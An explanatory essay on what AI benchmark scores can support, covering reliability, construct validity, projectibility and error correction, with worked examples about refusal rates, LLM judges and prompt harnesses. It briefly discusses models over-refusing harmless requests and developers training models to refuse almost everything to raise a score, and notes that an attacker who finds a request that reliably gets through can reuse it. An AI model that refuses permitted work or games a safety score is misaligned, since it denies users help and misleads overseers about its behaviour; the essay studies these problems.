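# Reliability, construct validity, projectibility and feedback-sensitive control in claims based on AI benchmarks

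## What can be claimed from a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a rule for scoring the responses, which companies and researchers use to measure AI systems. Many test language models, the systems behind chatbots. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. People quote that number in product announcements, news stories and arguments about which systems are safe to release, and they mostly treat it as a fact about how the model behaves in general.

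What can be claimed from a benchmark score depends on four properties. Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same, or distinguish models in the same way, when stated conditions of measurement vary. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the property it is said to measure, in the setting tested. Projectibility is whether a stated extension from observed cases to particular unobserved ones is warranted. Feedback-sensitive control means that a process detects departures from the claimed behaviour and corrects them. Reliability and construct validity are old ideas from psychological testing, while projectibility and control are recent additions to AI evaluation and so far have little evidence to support them.

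### One refusal rate, read four ways

Suppose a developer sends a model 200 harmful requests, one message at a time, asking how to make a poison at home, how to talk a pensioner out of her savings, and so on. The model refuses 192 and helps with the other eight. The developer then reports that the model "refuses harmful requests 96% of the time".

The division is correct. But the developer's record concerns 200 particular messages on one past occasion, and the report concerns harmful requests as a class, in a present tense with no end date. A reader could reasonably take it to mean any of these:

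1. If the developer repeated the test, the model would again refuse about 96% of the requests.
2. The refusals reflect recognition of harm, as opposed to a reaction to alarming words or a habit of refusing most things.
3. The model will refuse at a similar rate outside the test: with other prompts, against people who are trying to get round it, in later versions and in other uses.
4. If the model stopped refusing, somebody or something would notice and repair the loss.

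The claim about a retest is a claim of reliability, and the developer can check it cheaply. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a request that met with a refusal on Monday may get an answer on Tuesday. If five reruns all gave totals between 190 and 194, the 96% would look solid, at least as a total. (Different requests might still slip through each time.)

Rerunning the benchmark can't show whether a model recognizes harm, which is a question of construct validity. All 200 requests are harmful, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. A model that refused requests containing words like "poison" could score nearly as well, but it would also refuse to help a parent whose child had just swallowed poison. Brett Reynolds (2026) argues in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark that records only "refused" or "answered" doesn't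 show whether the model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. He cites tests of exaggerated safety in which models refused harmless requests because the wording resembled that of an unsafe topic.

Suppose the developer is right on both points. The 200 requests were still single messages in plain language, and the next harmful request may come forty messages into a conversation, or inside a story that the user has asked the model to continue. Extending the 96% to such cases is a projection, an inference from observed cases to specified unobserved ones. The test may support a projection to light rewordings of the same 200 requests, for example, but it gives no support for one to a determined attacker with a week to work. Because the support depends on the projection, it makes no sense to call the benchmark or the model itself projectible.

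The 200 responses don't show whether anyone would correct a drop in the refusal rate. If the developer updates the model next month and the rate falls to 70%, an engineer who reruns the test after every update might block the release, or nobody might check. The original test would have scored 192 either way, so evidence of control has to come from the arrangements around the model, such as retesting after updates.

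### Items, scorers and configurations

Each of the 200 requests is an item, and the scorer is whatever turns a response into a mark. For a multiple-choice question, the scorer can be a line of code that compares letters. But refusals take many forms, and some responses apologise and then help anyway. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to classify the first model's responses.

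An LLM judge can agree with people most of the time and still be useless. A judge that marked every response as a refusal would agree with a careful human reader on 192 of the developer's 200 cases, but would miss all eight cases that matter. Reynolds found a similar problem in a small pilot, in which an LLM judge graded three models' responses to 18 test items, 54 responses in all, and could see the expected behaviour for each item. The judge's exact agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1%, depending on the kind of label, but it was zero on the responses he had labelled as risky and on those he had labelled as partial successes. When he repeated the grading with three judge models under two information conditions, no combination found more than two of the eleven partial successes. Eighteen items and one person's provisional labels can't give an error rate for LLM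 judges in general, but they do show that a high agreement figure needs to be broken down by label before anyone relies on it.

A judge may also apply a standard other than the one in its instructions. Alloula and colleagues, whose results Reynolds reports, gave judges altered definitions of safety. Following those definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average. If the developer in the refusal example defines refusal in an unusual way, the 96% may reflect the judge's definition instead.

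A benchmark claim also needs to name the configuration tested, which is the model build together with its prompt, settings, tools and surrounding software. The prompt includes any standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, and changing those can alter a refusal rate considerably. In a second paper, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) treats a bare model, the same model with access to a database, a finished application and the application's output after human review as four different objects, and denies that a shared product name establishes continuity among them. The scorer is not part of the configuration, so replacing an LLM judge changes the measurement but not the tested system. Replacing the model build changes the system instead, and each change calls for a different kind of new evidence.

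A construct is the property that a benchmark is said to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness, as opposed to the responses it records. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which an evaluator can observe directly. Its example is a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim that this system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is about a criterion, and is a fairly short step from the olympiad result. The claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert is about a construct, and olympiad answers support it much less well, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking. Salaudeen and colleagues require more evidence as the gap between what is measured and what is claimed widens. The developer's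 phrase "refuses harmful requests" sounds like a claim about a criterion, but most readers will take it as a claim about a construct, such as "is safe", which needs more evidence.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, held that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of scores. On their view, we can't say whether the 200-request benchmark is valid until someone specifies what its score is supposed to mean and what it is for.

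*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, a proposal from 2023, mentions that a valid test of numerical reasoning should draw on numerical reasoning and not on language proficiency. A school test made up of long word problems may sort fluent readers by numeracy quite well, but it sorts children who arrived in the country last month largely by how much they can read. A verdict on the validity of the test alone would therefore be wrong about one of the two groups.

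The same refusal score can be reliable enough for one use and worthless for another. An engineer might compare this week's build with last week's on the same 200 requests to find out whether a change in training has made refusals worse. She needs to know that the judge scores both builds the same way and that random variation in the score is no larger than the difference she is looking for. A sales team might use the same 96% to tell schools that a tutoring product is safe for children. That claim requires evidence about what children ask, about the product's full configuration, and about whether refusal is the right response, since a pupil who mentions self-harm needs something better than a refusal.

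Kane writes out the interpretation and use of a score as a sequence of inferences and assumptions, and requires more support for each when the claim is more ambitious. Messick listed the possible sources of support, which Reynolds summarizes as the content of the test, the processes that produce the responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations with outside variables, and the consequences of using them. Consequences matter because a developer who trains models to raise this particular score will be rewarded for making them refuse almost everything, and anyone deciding what the score means a year later needs to know that.

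In practice, benchmark data can still be useful when one interpretation of them fails, as Salaudeen and colleagues insist. Olympiad accuracy, for instance, may be a poor measure of reasoning and still support some narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues also note that the view is widely held but not universal, and that Denny Borsboom and colleagues are among those who reject it.

Messick and Kane's notion of validity, taken in full, also covers extensions to untested cases. Salaudeen and colleagues call that part external validity and list it separately from construct validity. One may therefore fairly object that projectibility is an old idea under a new label. Reynolds concedes much of this. He says that Kane's approach has room for every assumption he wants evaluators to examine, and he claims only to make identifying those assumptions systematic. The case for a separate word is practical.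 Evidence that refusals reflect recognition of harm in the tested setting and evidence that they will survive a new kind of attack come from different studies, and a single verdict of "valid" makes it easy to do only the first study and claim the results of both.

### Where the four ideas come from, and how far each is established

Reliability and construct validity come from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits. The classic statement of construct validity is a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and AI researchers have been borrowing from psychometrics for several years. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) applied both ideas to the complaint that a model's performance shifts with the wording of the prompt. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use interactively, divides reliability into stability over time,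 equivalence across versions of a test, and internal consistency, and it warns that measures can be reliable without being valid. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) restated Cronbach and Meehl's idea for experiments on people who work with AI tools.

The concepts are well established, but AI evaluators don't reliably use them. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, Melanie Mitchell complained that almost all benchmark studies report only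 accuracy. She wants to know, among other things, how often a system gives the same answer to a repeated prompt. She also cautions that a test with good construct validity for humans may rest on assumptions that fail for a machine, which can memorize material or exploit shortcuts in ways that people can't.

Projectibility goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that any set of observations fits rival generalizations, so we can't decide which one to extend from fit alone. Philosophers then used the idea mostly in theories of natural kinds, which are categories such as gold or tiger that support inferences from some members to others. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, observes that most of these theories treat projectibility as necessary but not sufficient for a natural kind. The fourth idea grew out of Richard Boyd's theory, which holds that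 some properties regularly occur together because a mechanism keeps them together.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, carried Boyd's account over to AI. His target was the snapshot test. He imagined a model that scores 70% on reasoning and then, a day later in a fresh session, 30% on similar problems, and he proposed separate indices for whether a profile of abilities persists, whether a system retains what it has learned, and whether its errors shrink when it gets a chance to correct them. At that stage he still filed error correction under stability. By August 2026 he had pulled the two apart. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, writes that "neither past stability nor projectibility by itself establishes live error detection and repair", and a behaviour may indeed be steady and predictable for years with nobody watching it. His subject in that paper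 is factual accuracy. Applying the same distinction to refusals, as the fourth reading of the 96% does, takes it a step beyond the case he worked out, and "feedback-sensitive control" is a working label for the result. (It has no connection with "AI control" in the sense of protocols for containing a model that its developers don't trust.)

Reliability and construct validity have decades of theory and method behind them, but the application of projectibility and feedback-sensitive control to AI benchmarks rests largely on papers by one author, Reynolds, from a single year. Reynolds acknowledges that these ideas have had little testing. The results in his main worked example of projectibility, about a legal research assistant, are constructed, and he says that his simulations don't validate the framework against what happens in deployment. He also says that he could no longer claim his account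 of correction predicts anything extra if a simpler model, which looks only at the information available to a system, predicted new cases equally well.

Nobody has yet shown that evaluators make better decisions when they keep the four properties apart. Reynolds proposes a kind of study that could begin to show this. Evaluators would work with and without his audit of the steps in an argument, and researchers would compare the decisions they reach, the failures they catch and the claims they revise.

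## How stable is the score, and under which changes?

If the developer in the refusal example sends the same 200 requests again and the model refuses 191 instead of 192, the change is no cause for concern. A drop to 160 after a colleague rewrites the model's standing instructions is. The score changed for different reasons in the two cases, so calling it "reliable" means little until the developer names the changes it is supposed to withstand.

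Classical test theory, the older of psychometrics' two main treatments of reliability, puts all such changes together. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that a model would get over endless repetitions of the test. It needn't be the truth about the model: if a scorer miscounts one kind of refusal every time, the miscount becomes part of the true score. As long as errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

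reliability = variance of T / variance of X

The variances are taken across models, so a reliability of 1 means that every difference between the models' scores is real, and 0.5 means that half the variance in scores is error.

But the developer could repeat the test with the same wording, new wording, new requests or a different judge, and each kind of repetition would give a different error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, makes the kind of repetition explicit by splitting the error into parts, one for each facet. A facet is any condition of measurement that can vary, such as the item, the prompt template, the run or the scorer, and each facet has its own variance.

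### One set of scores with two reliabilities

Suppose an evaluator tests many models on one benchmark, using several prompt templates (fixed wordings that surround each item) and running each several times. She estimates three variances, in squared percentage points:

- 36 for differences between models, averaged over templates and runs
- 12 for model by template, because some wordings suit some models better than others
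- 8 for model by run, the random variation when a model gets the same template again

She then publishes a ranking based on 20 runs of each model with a single template. Averaging over 20 runs cuts the run variance from 8 to 0.4 but leaves the template variance at 12, because all 20 runs used the same wording. The published scores therefore have a variance of 36 + 12 + 0.4 = 48.4.

If only that template matters, perhaps because a company will ship exactly that wording, a model's fit with the template is part of what she wants to measure, and the reliability is 48/48.4, or 0.99. If her claim covers other templates too, the fit with this one counts as error, and the reliability is 36/48.4, or 0.74. Even a thousand more runs on this template couldn't raise the second figure above 36/48, or 0.75. Spreading the same 20 runs over four templates would raise it to 36/39.4, or 0.91, provided the four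 fairly represent the templates her claim covers.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that a design can detect with 95% confidence, which is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. In this example, two models need to differ by about 1.8 percentage points if the claim covers only the one template, and by about 9.8 points if it covers others. A five-point lead would therefore be large enough for the narrow claim but not for the broad one.

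These figures apply to comparisons between models. A template that lowers every model's score by five points does not change the comparisons, but it does affect any claim about a rate, such as the developer's 96%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) therefore distinguishes relative reliability from absolute reliability, which counts every source of variance as error, including shifts that all models share. If these shared shifts had a variance of 10 across templates in the example, the absolute reliability for the broad claim would be 36/58.4, or 0.62.

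An evaluator can run a decision study, which uses variances estimated from a small pilot to work out how many items, templates and runs the full test needs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying in the pilot the factors that will vary in deployment. With language models, items, templates and runs all draw on a single budget of model calls, so evaluators can trade one against another, whereas with human examiners each extra rater or occasion is a separate practical problem.

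### Low reliability without unsteady scores

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between models, so it can be low even when scores barely change between runs. Suppose ten models have true refusal rates close to 96%, with a variance of 0.04, and rerunning the test adds an error variance of 0.09. A typical score then moves by only about 0.3 points from run to run, but the reliability is 0.04/0.13, or 0.31. If the evaluator adds some much weaker models and the true variance rises to 36, the reliability rises to 0.998, even though the error variance is still 0.09.

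The low figure would be a good reason not to rank the ten models, but no reason to doubt that each refuses about 96% of the requests. Evaluators should report the error in points as well as the coefficient, because readers can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the scores are unreliable or only the ranking is. Anand prefers the detectable difference because its formula doesn't contain the variance between systems, which is hard to estimate even with a few dozen systems. In Anand's data, the uncertainty was about 7% either way for the detectable difference and over 100% for the between-system variance.

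Frontier models often score alike. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of items. Easy items help make such models hard to tell apart. According to *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design from Stanford AIMS Lab, the information that an item gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p) in the simplest model of test responses, where p is the probability of a correct answer. An item that a model passes half the time gives 0.25, and one that it passes 99% of the time gives about 0.01. A benchmark full of such easy items will produce highly repeatable scores but very little information about which model is better.

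### Prompts, harnesses and repeat runs

Recent measurements suggest that the choice of prompt and scoring method can affect a score far more than randomness in how a model picks its words. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) removed that randomness by having each model always choose its most probable next word. Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 versions of the harness, the code that presents questions and reads answers. The versions differed in the order of the options, the format of the prompt, and whether the code read the answer from the model's text or took the option the model rated most probable.

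One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the version. Another ranked 11th of the 12 models in the reference version and first in a different one. The headline result that four different models could come first somewhat overstates the instability, since two of them came first in 24 of the 26 versions and the other two came first once each, by one question and by three. Changing the scoring method had the largest effect. With the other choices fixed, the share of questions a model got right under every scoring method averaged 31%, compared with 40% under every prompt format and 60% under every order of the options.

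Reading probabilities and reading text are arguably two different tests, which would make the 31% less alarming. But papers often don't say which method they used, so readers can't know which test produced the number. Parupudi's count of stable answers is also strict, because a model must be right in all 26 versions to get credit, and adding versions can only lower the total. Parupudi claims only that the order of neighbouring models depends on questions whose marks change with the harness, not that the models are equally capable.

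*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to safety scores, testing models on four benchmarks inside four scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools or organizes its work. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of random variance, accounting for about 59%, so a good result on one safety benchmark is rather weak evidence of a model's rank on another. Even with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected reliability was only 0.51. That projection is uncertain, because alternative analyses gave values from 0.00 to 0.58 with intervals that all included zero. None of these estimates supports a general ranking of models by safety.

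Repeat runs are the easiest facet to measure, but researchers often skip them. Anand audited 628 papers and found that only 17% to 20%, depending on whether people or models did the coding, stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A single run can't separate random variation from other influences on the score. Repeat runs can also mislead. When Anand first asked LLM judges to score the same responses again, 99.8% of the repeated scores were byte-identical because the service relaying the requests had returned stored answers, which could be mistaken for consistency in the judges.

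### A steady average over unsteady items

A benchmark's total score can stay the same while the individual answers change. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) put the answer options of each question in four different orders. On WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, accuracy varied by only 0.8 percentage points across the four orders, but the model gave the same answer in all four on just 62.6% of the questions. On the corresponding biology test, accuracy varied more, by 1.3 points, but the answers were more consistent, with 89.4% of them the same in all four orders.

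Three statistics distinguish such cases. Each of n items is scored under an original condition and an altered one, and Δᵢ is the change in item i's score, on a scale from 0 (never correct) to 1 (always correct).

- Net change is the mean of the changes: (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n
- Item instability is the mean size of the changes, ignoring their direction: (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n
- Worst-tail degradation is the mean loss among the items that deteriorated most, usually the worst tenth: −1 times the mean of the lowest 10% of the Δᵢ

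If 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 deteriorate by 0.20, net change is zero, while item instability and worst-tail degradation are both 0.20.

The definitions of item instability and worst-tail degradation come from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of meaningless text, random strings of letters, placed before it. The 20 answers with added text were spread over ten different texts.

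Across the resulting 32 model-benchmark comparisons, Reynolds reports a median absolute net change of 0.0068, under one percentage point, and a median item instability of 0.0678, nearly seven points. One of the clearest cases is gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy didn't change to the first decimal place, but the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 19.7 points on average, after a correction for sampling noise.

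A question that a model gets right half the time might score 9 of 20 in one condition and 11 of 20 in the other by luck alone. Because instability ignores direction, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much instability luck would produce by resampling the answers given without the meaningless text, and subtracted it. The median of 0.0678 appears to be the uncorrected figure; their corrected values have a median of about 0.040. After the correction, instability is still roughly six times the net change, down from ten times.

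Noise affects worst-tail degradation more, because selecting the worst results also selects for bad luck. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correction lowered the degradation from 20.6 to 10.0 points. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half, they got 12.0 points.

The 32 comparisons are not independent, because all eight models answered the same questions within each benchmark and four of the eight come from OpenAI. Most of the tests were also run with reasoning off or at its minimum setting. When Zhang and colleagues prompted gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The effect is therefore probably smaller for users of reasoning models than in these tests, though more reasoning didn't remove it.

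If the same items were unstable for every model, benchmark designers could repair or drop them. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this on MMLU-Pro, where the correlation between different models' item changes averaged 0.00. The changes were fairly repeatable within each model, though, with an average correlation of 0.73 between random halves of the data. In contrast, *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of questions about documents, the overlap between different configurations' least stable items was 8.9 times the level expected by chance. A small comparison suggested that some of this overlap came from shared infrastructure. The two studies disturbed the models differently, so both may be right. For now, an evaluator can't assume that an item that is stable for one model will be stable for another.

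A model can be dangerous even when all three statistics are zero. Reynolds constructs a benchmark of 100 items in which ten go badly wrong under both conditions, each with an expected loss of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Net change, item instability and worst-tail degradation are all zero because nothing changes between the conditions, and they would also be zero for a benchmark without the ten failures. In a simulation built to have this pattern, Reynolds estimated the worst-tail change at 0.0013 and the average loss in the worst tenth at 0.7911. The refusal benchmark could have the same problem. If the same eight requests get through every time, the 96% score is perfectly stable, but anyone who finds one of those requests can rely on it to work again.

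### Scorers add error of their own

A score also depends on who or what assigns the marks. The usual check on an LLM judge is its percentage agreement with a person, and this misleads when one label dominates, as it did for the judge that marked every response as a refusal. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the agreement observed with the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

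kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that always answers "refusal", both observed and chance agreement are 0.96, so kappa is zero.

In Reynolds's pilot of 54 responses, most of the judge's agreement figures were close to what it would have got by always choosing the most common label.

| Kind of label | Exact agreement | Always choosing the commonest label | Kappa | Less common labels matched |
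|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risky responses |
| Type of risk | 83.3% | 81.5% | 0.27 | 1 of 10 |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |
| Cause of failure | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.40 | 6 of 18 |

On safety risk, the judge did worse than a rule that approves every response. Kappa also needs careful interpretation, because the high value of 0.79 for refusals rests on two responses. The 54 responses came from only 18 items, each answered by three models, so they carry less information than 54 separate items would. When Reynolds allowed for this, the interval for kappa on task success ran from −0.10 to 0.54, too wide to show whether the judge did better than chance.

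A higher score may even come from a cruder judge. Of the three judge models that Reynolds tried, only mistral-small:24b beat the 66.7% agreement on task success that a judge could reach without telling items apart. It reached 77.8% when it could see the expected behaviour for each item, but in that condition it never used the label "partial success". It gained agreement by reducing a three-way distinction to a two-way one, which makes it little use to someone who needs to find the half-finished jobs.

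Choosing a single judge also limits reliability in the way that choosing a single template did. Some judges favour some systems, and asking the same judge to mark more items doesn't average that preference away. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of system by judge)

Anand measured this ceiling with nine judges scoring responses from 0 to 5. It was 0.60 on items from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation. It rose to 0.80 when Anand kept only the six current-generation judges and dropped three others, including a deliberately weak one, and it was higher still on the other three sets of items. How serious the limit is therefore depends on which judges an evaluator would consider using, and papers rarely report this.

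Changing the scoring method can help more than adding judges. When judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986 in a test of 11 systems, so one judge was enough. But a response shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system's response shown second, so evaluators who use this method need to try both orders. Many published improvements are too small for the benchmarks to detect reliably, though some may well be real. Anand recovered 60 claimed gains from papers that scored responses singly. The median gain was 0.28 on the five-point scale, while the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24.

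### Do errors multiply in agent tests?

Tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, have more places for error to enter. A language model may write the tasks, another may play the user, and a third may judge the result. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that the losses at these stages multiply. It writes the validity of the whole evaluation as

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

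where the three factors stand for the tasks, the simulated users and the judging. If a test loses 30% of its valid signal at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, it retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%.

The warning is sensible, but the formula gives weaker support than it seems to, and the paper calls it a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. Suppose, on the simplest reading, that the three losses are spoiled tasks out of 100. Then between 25 and 70 tasks survive, from 25 if the losses all fall on different tasks to 70 if they overlap as much as possible. The product of 42 holds if the losses are independent, but without that assumption it is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Independence is doubtful because an ambiguous task is likely to cause errors in the simulated user and the judge as well. Shared bias could also have the opposite effect, as the paper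 notes for tests whose components come from one provider, because the components may agree with each other and make each stage look sounder than it is.

Nobody can yet fill in the formula for the agent benchmarks that the paper examines, either. The paper finds evidence of losses in the tasks and the simulated users, but no usable figure for the judging. Three of the four benchmarks score with a fixed rule, so there is no second scorer to compare. The fourth uses an LLM judge for part of its scoring, with no published comparison between that judge and people. Of the 55 publications on agent evaluation that the paper surveys, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. These publications were chosen to cover known problems, so this isn't a rate for the whole field.

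The simulated user is the stage with the clearest measurement. The paper reports that Seshadri and colleagues tested agents on retail tasks and found that success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. In generalizability theory, the simulator is another facet, so a result from one simulated customer has the same weakness as a result from one template. Estimating the variance due to the simulator directly would be more informative than multiplying three percentages whose relation is unknown.

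Errors can also build up inside a single task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their item-level changes, since one altered answer early on may lead to an irreversible action or mislead every later step. They measured only single questions and leave the build-up over long tasks to future work. Real agents sometimes notice and undo their mistakes, which would make the 37% too low. They also sometimes repeat a mistake because it remains in their notes, so their mistakes aren't always independent.

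The average success rate hides this variation, much as it hides unstable items. One agent might complete the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, while another completes each task with a probability of 0.6. Both score about 60% on any run. Over five attempts at every task, the first agent would succeed all five times on 60 tasks, and the second on about eight. A business that needs the same job done every morning could use the first agent for the 60 tasks it can do, but could hardly use the second without someone checking its work. Evaluators can tell the two apart by repeating each task and publishing the results for each one.

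## Does the score mean what its label says?

A benchmark can give consistent scores and still measure something other than the ability named on its label. bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, includes questions about how to get from one room to another, some with two-word answers such as "west north". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran it with an instruction to reply with a single word. In their sample of 1,000 items, 52 needed two words, so a model that obeyed the instruction got them wrong. Of their 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. A rerun would probably give much the same result, but it wouldn't show whether the models can work out the routes.

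Desai and colleagues could find that fault by reading the items, and they left bAbI out of their analysis. A label such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" is harder to check, because there is no answer key for how well a model reasons. Testing theorists disagree about what would count as evidence.

### Three theories of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network. For instance, good reasoners should solve syllogisms, continue number sequences and tend to have good working memories, but they needn't be better than other people at reading emotions. The label "reasoning test" is justified if the test's scores show these relations.

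For Messick and Kane, validity lies in the argument from a score to an interpretation and use, and an evaluator has to support each step.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is simpler and stricter. A test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes its liquid expand, whether or not anyone has compared it with anything else. On this account, a test that correlates with everything it should can still be invalid if something other than the attribute produces the scores.

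In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should follow Cronbach and Meehl. He finds Borsboom's account too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside models have mostly found narrow ones, such as those for addition. He objects that Messick and Kane ask whether inferences from a score are warranted but give little help in saying what reasoning is.

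He proposes that researchers first set out a network, then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks in it, check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts, and resolve any conflicts. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which treats reasoning as one of several broad abilities, each made up of narrower tasks, and explains the correlations among the broad abilities by a general factor.

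An evaluator who prefers Kane's approach can reply that an argument doesn't always need a definition of a construct. A claim about a criterion, such as answering textbook questions on linear algebra, needs a representative sample of those questions but no theory of reasoning. If she claims to measure reasoning, Kane holds that she will typically need a network, as Freiesleben acknowledges. She then has to defend the network as another assumption. This seems a good reply. The two sides then disagree mainly about where to begin, though Freiesleben's complaint still applies to anyone who uses "reasoning" without saying what it predicts.

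Freiesleben's own proposal has trouble when the network and the scores conflict. He cites studies suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit the human theory. The benchmarks may be bad, or these abilities may be organized differently in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature, but he accepts that the network for models may end up different from the human one. If researchers start with the benchmarks, though, they could keep revising them until the models look like people. Borsboom's objection that correlations never suffice, however large, also stands. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, correlations should follow from it, so they are necessary but don't prove that it exists.

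### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

All three camps can use evidence from correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between a test and other tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a third check in 1959, measuring several constructs by several methods to see whether tests agree because they share a method. Two multiple-choice tests, for example, might rank models similarly only because some models are better at multiple choice.

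Desai and colleagues applied these checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 labelled with capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 with safety concepts such as refusal and bias. They grouped the benchmarks by construct, using the descriptions in the original papers, and ran up to 1,000 items from each on models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and on closed models of undisclosed size. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the better models and four others, including bAbI, whose scores depended on the format of the answer. They calculated a Spearman correlation for each pair of the remaining 48, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

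The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. For refusal, bias and safety detection (telling safe text from unsafe), many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore choose two published bias benchmarks and get unrelated rankings of the same models.

However, capability benchmarks agreed just as well with benchmarks carrying other labels. Apart from summarization, the average correlation within a capability label and the average between labels differed by 0.00. Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, using a standard formula for the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

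P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a version with one θ per model for both benchmarks against a version with two, and measured how much better the second predicted held-out answers. They used AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A second θ raised AUC by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. So reasoning benchmarks were no easier to tell apart from knowledge benchmarks than from each other.

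This result means that a high score on one of these reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence of reasoning in particular. It doesn't establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates well with vocabulary because both grow with age. Models that differ a thousandfold in size probably differ in almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. They also limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens, a few words at most, so most models had no room to work through a problem. This may have made the reasoning tests more like knowledge tests.

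Safety benchmarks may also agree weakly because refusal is several different things. A model could be strict about weapons and lax about fraud, for example. Desai and colleagues say that low correlations don't prove the benchmarks are badly constructed. But if refusal is several things, "refusal score" is a misleading name for what any one of these benchmarks measures.

### Bias benchmarks that follow something else

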